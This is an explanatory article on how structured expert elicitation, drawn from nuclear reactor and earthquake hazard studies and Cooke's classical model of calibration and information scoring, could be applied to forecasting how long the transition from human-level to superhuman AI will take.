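# Eliciting expert judgment on how long the transition to superhuman AI will take

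## The length of the transition and how expert judgment is elicited

The transition to superhuman AI is the period between the arrival of AI systems that match skilled people and the arrival of systems that far exceed them. Forecasts of its length range from a few months to several decades. Nobody has observed such a transition, so every forecast relies heavily on judgment. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and epidemiologists have long had the same problem with dangers they could not measure. Their fields use structured elicitation, a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

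Governments would use an estimate of the transition's length to decide what they must have ready beforehand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress during a sharp acceleration would outpace normal policymaking. Health agencies could compare that estimate with the time their countermeasures take. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture it and give it to patients one by one. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, gathered forecasts of AI-driven acceleration to help it interpret test results. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and models of AI progress, uses its forecasts to argue for a pause in frontier development, as in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

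### Choosing the two milestones

Transition length is the time between a lower milestone of AI ability and a higher one, and it is undefined until someone specifies both.

An easy lower milestone is "weak AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means an AI that can do almost everything people can. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The four criteria in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* are all easy for a typical college-educated person to meet: a Turing test, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and the exploration of all 24 rooms in an old Atari game.

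"High-level machine intelligence" sounds similar but can mean a much higher level of capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines it as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older questionnaire by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), uses the same term for a lower bar, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that machines would surpass any human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. Measuring the transition from the 2024 survey's definition would leave out most of the interval they asked about.

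The AI Futures Project divides the transition into smaller steps and ties the early ones to AI research. In August 2026, it defined an automated coder as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep the AI and let its human software engineers go. The next step is a superhuman AI researcher, which Lifland and colleagues place roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The step after that is AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls TED-AI, short for "top-expert-dominating AI".

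Definitions of superintelligence differ too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Metaculus's definition requires only parity with the best human in each field, but the fields include professional sport and cooking, so forecasters there have to consider robots as well.

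Another Metaculus user, casens (2021), asked directly about the length of the transition in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question about the time until the first superintelligence. The answers appear below alongside forecasts for other pairs of milestones.

| From | To | Forecast | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions | Median 22 months | Metaculus users, October 2025 |
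| Weak AGI | Superintelligence | Median 33 months | Metaculus users, October 2025 |
| Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 years | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, December 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | Lower milestone likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of the higher one before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

Some of the spread comes from disagreement among forecasters, and some from the year between the earliest and latest forecasts. But moving one endpoint is enough to change the answer, as the ten-month difference between the first two rows suggests.

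Forecasters also need to estimate the interval itself, not only the dates when it starts and ends. In late October 2025, Metaculus users forecast weak AGI in October 2027, superintelligence 33 months after weak AGI, and the first "general" AI, a harder milestone than weak AGI, in June 2033. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before general AI. Different groups of users answered the three questions, and the difference between two median dates need not equal the median difference, but it is still hard to see how one person could hold all three views.

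Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster assumes about policy. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. An expert who expects governments to intervene, but doesn't say so, would be answering a different question.

### Why ask experts at all

No transition to superhuman AI has happened yet, so nobody can compute a frequency from past cases, as actuaries do when they price car insurance from records of millions of accidents.

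Researchers can measure the inputs to AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times in hardware per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithms, then round the product down from a little over 11. Researchers lack data on how much each further tenfold increase would improve abilities above the human level. Abilities grow exponentially if they are proportional to effective compute, but progress is slow if each equal step in ability needs several times more compute than the last.

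The answer becomes even more sensitive once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues use a number *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe the balance between diminishing returns and the growing workforce of AI researchers. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

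The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a less explosive result. When better research judgment was the only driver, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the last in the median case, though doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. This ratio strongly affects the length of the transition. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 1.6 years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, but 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long.

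Historical data do not settle which case is real. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on *r* rests on limited data and stylised assumptions, and that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called AI-driven acceleration "a very poorly understood phenomenon" and trusted the group's model less on the speed of the transition than on its start date.

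Structured elicitation arose for situations like this one, where policymakers have to act on sparse or missing evidence, as Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in a chapter for the OECD. Experts can account for things that a model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data or the automation of chip factories. But they have never seen such a transition, and the organisers of a panel need a way to tell whose probabilities deserve trust.

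### What an expert states, and how organisers check it

A panel's target question is the unknown quantity it is convened to estimate, such as the time from automated coder to superintelligence. An expert answers with a probability distribution, usually by giving three points on it: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert sees a 1-in-20 chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th (the median), and a 1-in-20 chance that it is above the 95th. An expert who answers "6 months, 3 years, 20 years" therefore puts 90% of the probability between 6 months and 20 years.

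A single best guess leaves out most of a forecaster's uncertainty. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before the median, and his 90th was 2085, more than fifty years after it.

Organisers may have to wait years for the answer to the target question, so they add seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, while the experts do not. A seed question about AI might concern the time horizon of the best public system next June. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons are less useful as milestones because, as the AI Futures Project points out, it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have.

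Experts answer the seed questions with the same three percentiles, and the organisers count where the true values fall. Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the median, nine between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so six or eight true values fall outside them instead of two.

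A single missed forecast is weak evidence of overconfidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%, so the estimate fell above the 95th percentile of all their distributions. A calibrated forecaster gets a result above their 95th percentile on about one question in 20. Organisers need several such misses, on questions that do not all depend on the same fact, before they can call somebody overconfident.

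Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because an expert can give very wide ranges. Organisers therefore also measure information, which is how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. If the background runs evenly from 0 to 50 years, its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 2.5, 25 and 47.5 years, and an expert who gives those numbers adds no information. Narrow ranges are useful only if the truth falls inside them at the right rate. Roger Cooke's classical model, the best-known scoring method, multiplies the calibration and information scores to set each expert's weight.

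### Combining the answers

The two common ways to merge several experts' distributions can give very different results. A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Quantile averaging instead averages the experts' values at each percentile, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

Suppose expert A expects the transition to take about a year, expert B expects it to take about ten years, and the organisers weight their forecasts equally. The figures below assume that each expert's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

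| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of under 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years | 50% |
| Expert B | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | under 0.1% |
| Quantile averaging | 2.75 years | 5.5 years | 11 years | under 0.1% |
| Linear pool | 0.6 years | 3.2 years | 17 years | 25% |

Quantile averaging gives a middle estimate of five and a half years, which A thinks almost impossible and B thinks improbably short. The linear pool preserves both opinions, but its median also falls where neither expert puts much probability, so a reader learns little from the median alone. A government that wants to know whether it might have less than a year would get a probability of practically zero from quantile averaging and one in four from the linear pool.

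Quantile averaging makes more sense when experts share a view of how the world works but differ on a particular number. With either method, organisers can replace equal weights with performance weights based on experts' scores on seed questions.

### Opinion surveys and structured elicitation

In an opinion survey, many people fill in the same questionnaire, and the organisers average the answers, usually with equal weights. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence. Such a survey is a good way to learn what a profession believes, but it does not check whether those beliefs are accurate, and the wording of the questions can change the answers considerably. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2047. For "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could do every occupation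 better and more cheaply than human workers, it reached 50% only in 2116, according to AI Impacts, the group behind the survey. Yet it is hard to name an occupation that machines able to do every task could not do. The question format also mattered. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities and half named probabilities for fixed years, and the AI Futures Project describes the effect of that difference as huge.

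Structured elicitation is slower and usually involves fewer people. Baret and colleagues describe a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer the seed and target questions alone. They then meet with a facilitator, mainly to make sure everyone understands the questions the same way. After the meeting, they answer the target questions again individually, and the organisers combine these final answers using performance weights. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own over further rounds.

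Baret and colleagues warn that valid performance weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. Discussion lets experts defer to whoever knows most about a point, but it can also lead to groupthink. Experts also don't always follow the protocol. In OECD studies of whether AI could pass tests written for humans, participants said in meetings how they would change their ratings, but none of them went back to the survey to change them.

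Organisers also have to decide who counts as an expert. Two obvious groups are AI researchers and superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are strongest in geopolitics, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of forecasts from 2022, also notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or long-range questions. Organisers can give both groups the same seed questions and weight each person's answers by their scores.

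## Nuclear safety: reactor accidents and earthquake hazard

Nuclear regulators have to judge the risk of accidents that have almost never happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the risk from US nuclear power plants and relied heavily on expert judgment where it lacked data. The team documented its steps so that other scientists could review them. The recorded estimates showed how far apart the experts were, which raised the questions of how to check and combine such estimates.

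### NUREG-1150

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a more formal procedure for NUREG-1150 (1990), its study of severe accidents at five US plants. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the procedure's principles, which were a response to criticism of earlier practice. Under these principles, the organisers should choose experts with diverse opinions, train them to state probabilities and avoid common biases, and document the findings completely.

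A later account divides the procedure into seven steps, which Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) adopted for their own work in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. The organisers first pick questions important enough to justify the expense. They choose the experts, then meet them to discuss and refine the questions. A specialist in elicitation trains the experts, who may know little about probability distributions even if they know a lot about reactors. Each expert then gives probabilities individually. Analysts combine the answers and look into the disagreements, and finally they write up the results with the experts' reasons.

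Refining the questions is difficult. In early work for NUREG-1150, analysts asked experts what internal pressure would burst the containment building of Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor. The experts assigned probabilities to five pressures but disagreed about what the probabilities meant. They could express uncertainty about a single true failure pressure, or they could estimate how often the building would fail at each pressure if the failure pressure varied at random. After much debate, the group decided that the random variation was small enough to ignore.

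NUREG-1150 combined the experts' answers in a linear pool with equal weights. If two experts disagreed, the combined curve ran halfway between theirs. The experts had to write down their reasons, but these didn't affect the weights, so a badly supported answer counted as much as a well supported one. This mattered a great deal in the study of earthquakes.

### Two studies of the same power plants

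In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, covered most of them. Each group produced hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength.

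A hazard curve depends on where and how often earthquakes occur, and on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Data on both were scarce because large earthquakes are rare in most of the eastern United States. To estimate where and how often earthquakes occur, Livermore questioned experts individually, while EPRI grouped its experts into teams. For ground motion, Livermore asked each member of a second panel to weight a set of models. EPRI's own analysts chose three models and weighted them.

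Both groups published in 1989. Their median hazard curves were fairly similar, but their means differed significantly at most eastern sites. A mean is much more sensitive than a median to one extreme answer. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 10,000, but the mean is 2.8 in 10,000, and the fifth expert's answer accounts for 71% of it. This matters because engineers use the mean hazard in risk analyses of whole plants and in design criteria.

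Livermore had such an expert, whom the documents call attenuation expert 5 (attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance). The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own nuclear facilities, compared the two studies with and without this expert. The ratios below, from DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992), are Livermore's median hazard divided by EPRI's, for shaking of a fifth of the acceleration of gravity.

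| Sites | Median site, with expert 5 | Median site, without | Average of sites, with expert 5 | Average of sites, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| All except Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

At the median site, Livermore's hazard was 67% higher than EPRI's with expert 5 included but only 6% higher without. The average ratio of Livermore's hazard to EPRI's across sites stayed well above 1 even without expert 5, largely because of the Gulf Coast. Expert 5 probably affected the mean curves more, since means are more sensitive to outliers than medians.

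According to a comment on DOE's draft guidelines in *Part A Comments Continued*, the averaged ground motion that DOE proposed to use was about 25–40% higher with expert 5 included than without. This compares the strength of shaking at a fixed probability, and the change in the probability of a given strength can be larger. If the yearly probability falls with the square of the acceleration, a 40% increase in strength at a fixed probability means nearly twice the probability at a fixed strength.

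DOE's guidelines kept expert 5 anyway. Their rationale was that the higher figures were conservative, so engineers would be less likely to need to redo their assessments once the dispute was settled, in perhaps two years. If an assessment called for major upgrades, engineers were to repeat it without expert 5. The commenter thought this inappropriate. It may have been sensible engineering, but it weighted an expert for reasons unrelated to whether the expert was right.

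The estimates of how often earthquakes occur had problems too. The consultancy Risk Engineering found that four of Livermore's experts gave unrealistically wide ranges (*Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues*). For earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston, South Carolina, one expert's range for the average interval ran from 20 days to 2,290 years. The short end implies about 18 such earthquakes a year, a rate that would have been obvious to residents. The long end exceeds the estimated interval between earthquakes like the great one of 1886, even though those should be much rarer than earthquakes above magnitude 5.

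The expert probably did not believe that there would be an earthquake every 20 days. Risk Engineering blamed the lack of feedback that would have let the experts compare their answers with the historical record. Budnitz and colleagues explain that such a result can arise when experts give separate ranges for two parameters of an equation, as they often do. Each range may look reasonable even though some combinations of the two are absurd. The same could happen with forecasts of AI. An expert might allow that AI's boost to research could first double in one month, and that each doubling could take half as long as the last. Together, these answers allow for a transition of under two months, perhaps without the expert noticing. Organisers can catch this by calculating what the answers imply and showing the expert the result.

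Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s. According to DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), the draft mean results for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, were significantly lower than before. The changes included revised answers from the seismicity experts and a narrower range of uncertainty about ground motion.

### The SSHAC guidelines

Neither side could fully explain the differences, so the NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly set up a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, chaired by Robert Budnitz, published their guidelines in 1997. They declined to rule on which study was correct. Their main conclusion was that hazard studies differ more because of their procedures than because of their Earth science.

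The committee aimed to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would reach if it did the study itself. The centre is where most of the support lies, the body is how the support spreads around it, and the range includes less popular views that evidence can still support. This "informed" community is partly hypothetical, because everyone in it is assumed to have seen the same data and heard the same arguments as the panel. The NRC's 2012 practical guidelines, NUREG-2117, changed the aim to representing the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. This made it clearer that a study should assess what the evidence supports rather than merely poll the profession.

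Budnitz and colleagues thought earlier studies had confused the roles of their experts. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis, as scientists normally do. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including those they dislike. A resource expert supplies knowledge of a particular dataset or method. One person can play several of these roles in turn, but everyone has to know which one that person is playing at any given time.

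Above them is the integrator, a person or small team that produces the final distribution and takes responsibility for it. How much help the integrator gets depends on the level of the study.

| Level | How the integrator reaches a distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | Brings them together to debate, then evaluates their arguments |
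| 4 | Runs a panel of evaluators and combines their judgments |

Higher levels cost more, so the choice depends on the budget and on how important and contentious the question is. One study can mix levels. For a large bridge in Illinois, the committee imagined a Level 3 debate about evidence of prehistoric earthquakes and a Level 1 review of everything else.

After hearing the proponents and each other, the experts in a Level 4 study first give their own estimates and uncertainties, then estimate what the whole informed community would say. An expert might reasonably give an estimate lower than the average he or she expects from the community. The integrator uses the estimates of the community's view to judge whether the panel is typical of the field.

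The committee expected experts to agree more readily on the second question than on the first, and its own trial workshops supported this. After long discussion, ground-motion specialists still disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they put weights on the whole range of models, their weights were very similar, so much of the apparent disagreement had come from making them choose only one.

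A National Research Council panel reviewed the guidelines and thought their most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation of their discussions can improve a hazard study. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) collected the experience from real applications, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued updated guidance as NUREG-2213 in 2018. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a Level 3 project that produced a new model of earthquake sources for the region between 2008 and 2011. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC asked plants in the region to use this model to re-evaluate their hazard, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*.

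### Weights without scores

SSHAC did not recommend a formula for scoring experts. Budnitz and colleagues thought that the mathematical methods of the time could not account for everything that matters when combining judgments. They also wanted to avoid asking who the best expert was, a question that causes resentment and is hard to answer in front of a regulator. Scoring would also have been difficult in practice because strong earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that organisers would have had few measurements to test experts against.

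The committee preferred equal weights only when the experts depended on shared evidence to the same degree, were equally credible, and formed an unbiased sample of their field. The last condition fails if, for example, one member of a panel of five insists on a model that nobody else accepts. If the organisers added four experts who agreed with the majority, equal weights would give the lone proponent's view 1/9 instead of 1/5.

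The same reasoning gave the committee a way to deal with outliers. In one past study, an expert had put a probability of 1 on earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout the northwestern United States. An integrator who cut this expert's weight would be overruling a scientist whom the organisers had picked as the equal of the others. But the expert might well agree that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold that view. In that case, a weight of 1/100 represents the field better than an equal weight of 1/5, and the integrator can use it without deciding who is right.

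This works only if people agree on who belongs to the field. Membership is fairly clear in seismology, but much less clear for the community informed about the transition to superhuman AI. A forecast of six months might be common in one group of researchers and very rare in another, so an integrator who chose the group would in effect choose how much weight that forecast gets.

### The integrator's discretion

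The integrator in a Level 4 study can have a lot of power, because the same small team helps to select the experts, leads their discussions and combines their answers. It can also remove a panel member, in consultation with the others. The rules for a hazard study at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, allowed this if an expert became an advocate for a single theory, kept arriving unprepared or was hostile to colleagues.

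The integrator does not have to use numerical weights. Budnitz and colleagues give an example in which two experts disagree because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. After studying their arguments, the integrator decides that the evidence probably has no bearing on very low values of the unknown quantity but might matter for moderate ones. The integrator then draws a new curve that no fixed weighting of the two experts would give.

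Livermore had avoided this kind of intervention in its first study because its staff did not want to influence the experts. Researchers who favour performance weights object instead that agreement on how to represent a community is the weakest kind of consensus a study can seek. Experts can all accept a distribution as a fair picture of their field even if none of them believes it and no one has checked it against measurements.

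SSHAC replied that mechanical averaging is also a choice, and that someone should be accountable for it. In the earlier studies, responsibility had been spread so widely that some experts felt no connection to the final results. The committee also placed checks on the integrator, who must explain the combined distribution to the panel, seek its agreement and publish the individual judgments alongside the result. Experts whose weight is in question can argue that their view is more common than it appears. Peer reviewers follow the work from the start, when they can still change its course. If a different weight would hardly affect the answer, the integrator should leave the weights equal to avoid the argument.

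These checks should stop an integrator from acting arbitrarily. They are much less useful against an error that the whole field shares, because the panel and the reviewers both come from it. If seismologists in general were overconfident, even a perfectly run SSHAC study would reproduce their overconfidence. Finding such an error requires asking the experts questions with known answers.

### The joint US-European study

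The NRC and the European Commission used such questions in the 1990s, in a joint study of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. Each had a computer program for estimating the consequences, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe, and they wanted to know how uncertain the programs' inputs were. The organisers built on the NUREG-1150 procedure, with training and individual interviews, and added seed questions.

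The panels covered the path of radioactive material from the reactor to the people it might harm. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists their subjects as the spread of material through the air and its deposition on the ground, its later behaviour and the resulting doses, food chains, doses inside the body, and early and late health effects. The first two panels, on dispersion and deposition, had eight experts each. *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty* mentions eight panels of US and European experts, while Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, count ten, seven of which had seed questions.

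Seed questions about the spread of a plume are easier to find than seed questions about the next great earthquake. Researchers can release a harmless tracer gas, measure its concentration downwind, and ask experts to predict the measurement without having seen it. Finding good seeds still took work, and radiation and energy institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands helped the organisers. For the three panels without seeds, the organisers had no measured performance on which to base weights.

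Performance weights treat an outlier very differently from SSHAC's method. In the earlier example, four experts put the yearly probability at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth at 1 in 1,000. Equal weights give a mean of 2.8 in 10,000. If the integrator decides that the fifth expert speaks for one specialist in a hundred, the mean falls to about 1.1 in 10,000. With performance weights, the result depends on the seed questions. The mean is 1 in 10,000 if the fifth expert does badly enough to get no weight, and 5.5 in 10,000 if that expert does well enough to earn half the total weight. Performance weights can therefore increase the influence of an unpopular view, which is close to impossible if the aim is to represent the community.

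Scoring the experts could also have helped with the Charleston problem, mainly because the information score is low for very wide ranges. Calibration is a weaker test for this problem. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 12% chance that the true answers to 20 seed questions will all fall inside their 90% ranges, so that result is weak evidence that the ranges are too wide.

The main result of the joint study, however, gave all experts equal weight instead of weighting them by performance, because its two sponsors wanted both sides of the Atlantic represented fairly. The panels balanced American and European experts for the same reason. Researchers at Delft University of Technology calculated performance-weighted distributions for dispersion and deposition separately. The lasting benefit of the seed questions was data on how real experts had performed, which went into an archive at Delft.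 Cooke and colleagues later used data from the archive to test other ways of setting weights, including one based on the experts' social networks. That method gave mixed results, and they concluded that it was no alternative to weights based on measured performance.

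## Cooke's classical model: scoring experts and testing the scores

The seed questions in the joint US-European study were meant for a scoring method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, had developed in the late 1980s. He called it the classical model by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. For each expert, the method uses the true answers to the seed questions to test the hypothesis that true values fall in the expert's ranges as often as the expert's probabilities imply.

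### The calibration score

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed question into four bins. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares of true values in these bins, *p*, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers sort the true answers to *N* seed questions into the bins and write *s* for the shares they observe. They measure the gap between *s* and *p* with a quantity called relative information:

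*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they differ more.

The organisers then multiply by 2*N*, because the same gap is stronger evidence over fifty questions than over five. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent of each other, 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution. It has three degrees of freedom because the shares in the four bins must add up to 1. The calibration score is the probability that a draw from this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's value, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A value of 7.8 gives a calibration score of 0.05, the conventional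 threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

With ten seeds, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the true values fall 1-4-4-1 across the bins. An expert whose ranges are a little too wide, so that the values fall 0-5-5-0, still gets 0.55. The score depends only on which bin each true value falls in, so if an expert's 95th percentile was 3 years, the score is the same whether the truth turns out to be 4 years or 40.

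### The information score and the weights

To score information, the organisers compare the expert's distribution for each question with a background distribution that spreads probability evenly over an interval. This is the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, usually extended by 10% at each end. The organisers also spread the expert's own probability evenly within each bin. The score for one question is the relative information of the expert's distribution with respect to the background, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four bins, where *r* is the bin's share of the interval. The expert's information score is the average over all the seeds.

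Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 50 years. An expert who answers "15, 25, 35" scores 0.55, and one who answers "20, 25, 30" scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) recommends spreading the background evenly on a logarithmic scale when experts think in orders of magnitude. This would suit transition lengths, which might be anything from months to decades.

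An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Calibration has much more influence on the weight, because information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore cannot make up for very poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

Finally, the organisers choose a cutoff and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below it. They can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cutoff so low that everybody counts. In the standard "optimised" version, they score the weighted panel on the seeds as if it were another expert, and choose the cutoff that gives the panel the highest score. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The others still affect the result slightly because their answers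 help to set the background intervals. The organisers also record these experts' reasoning.

Organisers more often use a version with separate weights for each question. It uses each expert's information score on that question instead of their average score, so experts who know little about a topic can give a wide range and count for less there.

### Why honesty pays in the long run

An expert who wants influence might give narrower ranges than they believe. Cooke therefore requires that, over enough seed questions, experts can maximise their expected weight only by stating their true beliefs. He introduced the cutoff to meet this requirement.

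If an honest expert expects true values to fall in the bins in the proportions *p*, then from the expert's point of view 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*) has the same chi-square distribution for any number of questions. With a cutoff of 0.05, the expert expects to pass about 95% of the time.

Now suppose the same expert states ranges so narrow that they privately expect 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the true values to fall in the four intervals. As the questions accumulate, the observed shares settle near these figures and *I*(*s*, *p*) settles near 0.31. The statistic then grows by about 0.62 with each question. After 50 questions it will be around 31, far above the 7.8 that corresponds to the cutoff, so the expert gets no weight. Narrower ranges raise the information score, but the weight stays at zero because that score is multiplied by zero. Ranges that are too wide also eventually lead to zero weight.

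Real panels have about ten seeds, so this long-run guarantee may not mean much. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. Over five seeds, this expert's average calibration score was 0.23, against 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated one. If an honest expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, halving the 90% ranges would produce almost exactly this level of overconfidence and roughly double the information score. The expected product of the two scores would be about 0.46 instead of 0.50, so exaggerating certainty would barely lower the expert's expected score over five seeds, though the penalty grows with each additional seed.

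### A worked example

Suppose three experts, Ada, Ben and Cleo, answer ten seed questions and then estimate the probability that the transition will take less than a year.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1-4-4-1 | 1-4-3-2 | 3-2-1-4 |
| *I*(*s*, *p*) | 0.044 | 0.178 | 1.057 |
| 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*) | 0.89 | 3.56 | 21.13 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
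| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% | 0.02% |
| Chance of a transition under 1 year | 20% | 5% | 97% |

With equal weights, the panel's answer is 41%, and Cleo alone contributes 32 of those percentage points. With performance weights, it is 14%.

The case for discounting Cleo is strong because seven of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. A calibrated expert would do that badly in about one in 110,000 panels. She could still be right about the transition, but her record gives little reason to take a stated 97% at face value.

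The difference between Ada and Ben is much less meaningful, because it comes from a single answer. Ten seeds are too few to rank experts as close as these two, although they are enough to identify one like Cleo. If one true value had landed just below Ben's 95th percentile instead of above it, his calibration would have equalled Ada's, his weight would have risen to 62%, and the panel's answer would have dropped to 11%. A cutoff above 0.31 would instead have removed Ben, and the answer would have been Ada's 20%.

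### How real experts have scored

Cooke and his collaborators keep a database of studies that used the classical model. The early studies vary a lot in quality and design, so *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were generally better funded and documented. The topics include invasive carp in Lake Erie, melting ice sheets, bioterrorism and mistakes by air traffic controllers. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds.

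Of the 320 experts in these studies, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, compared with about 16 expected if all had been well calibrated. Half of the 320 scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke concluded in a later article that this showed the need to validate experts. Still, the best-calibrated expert scored at least 0.05 in 26 of the 33 studies. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's.

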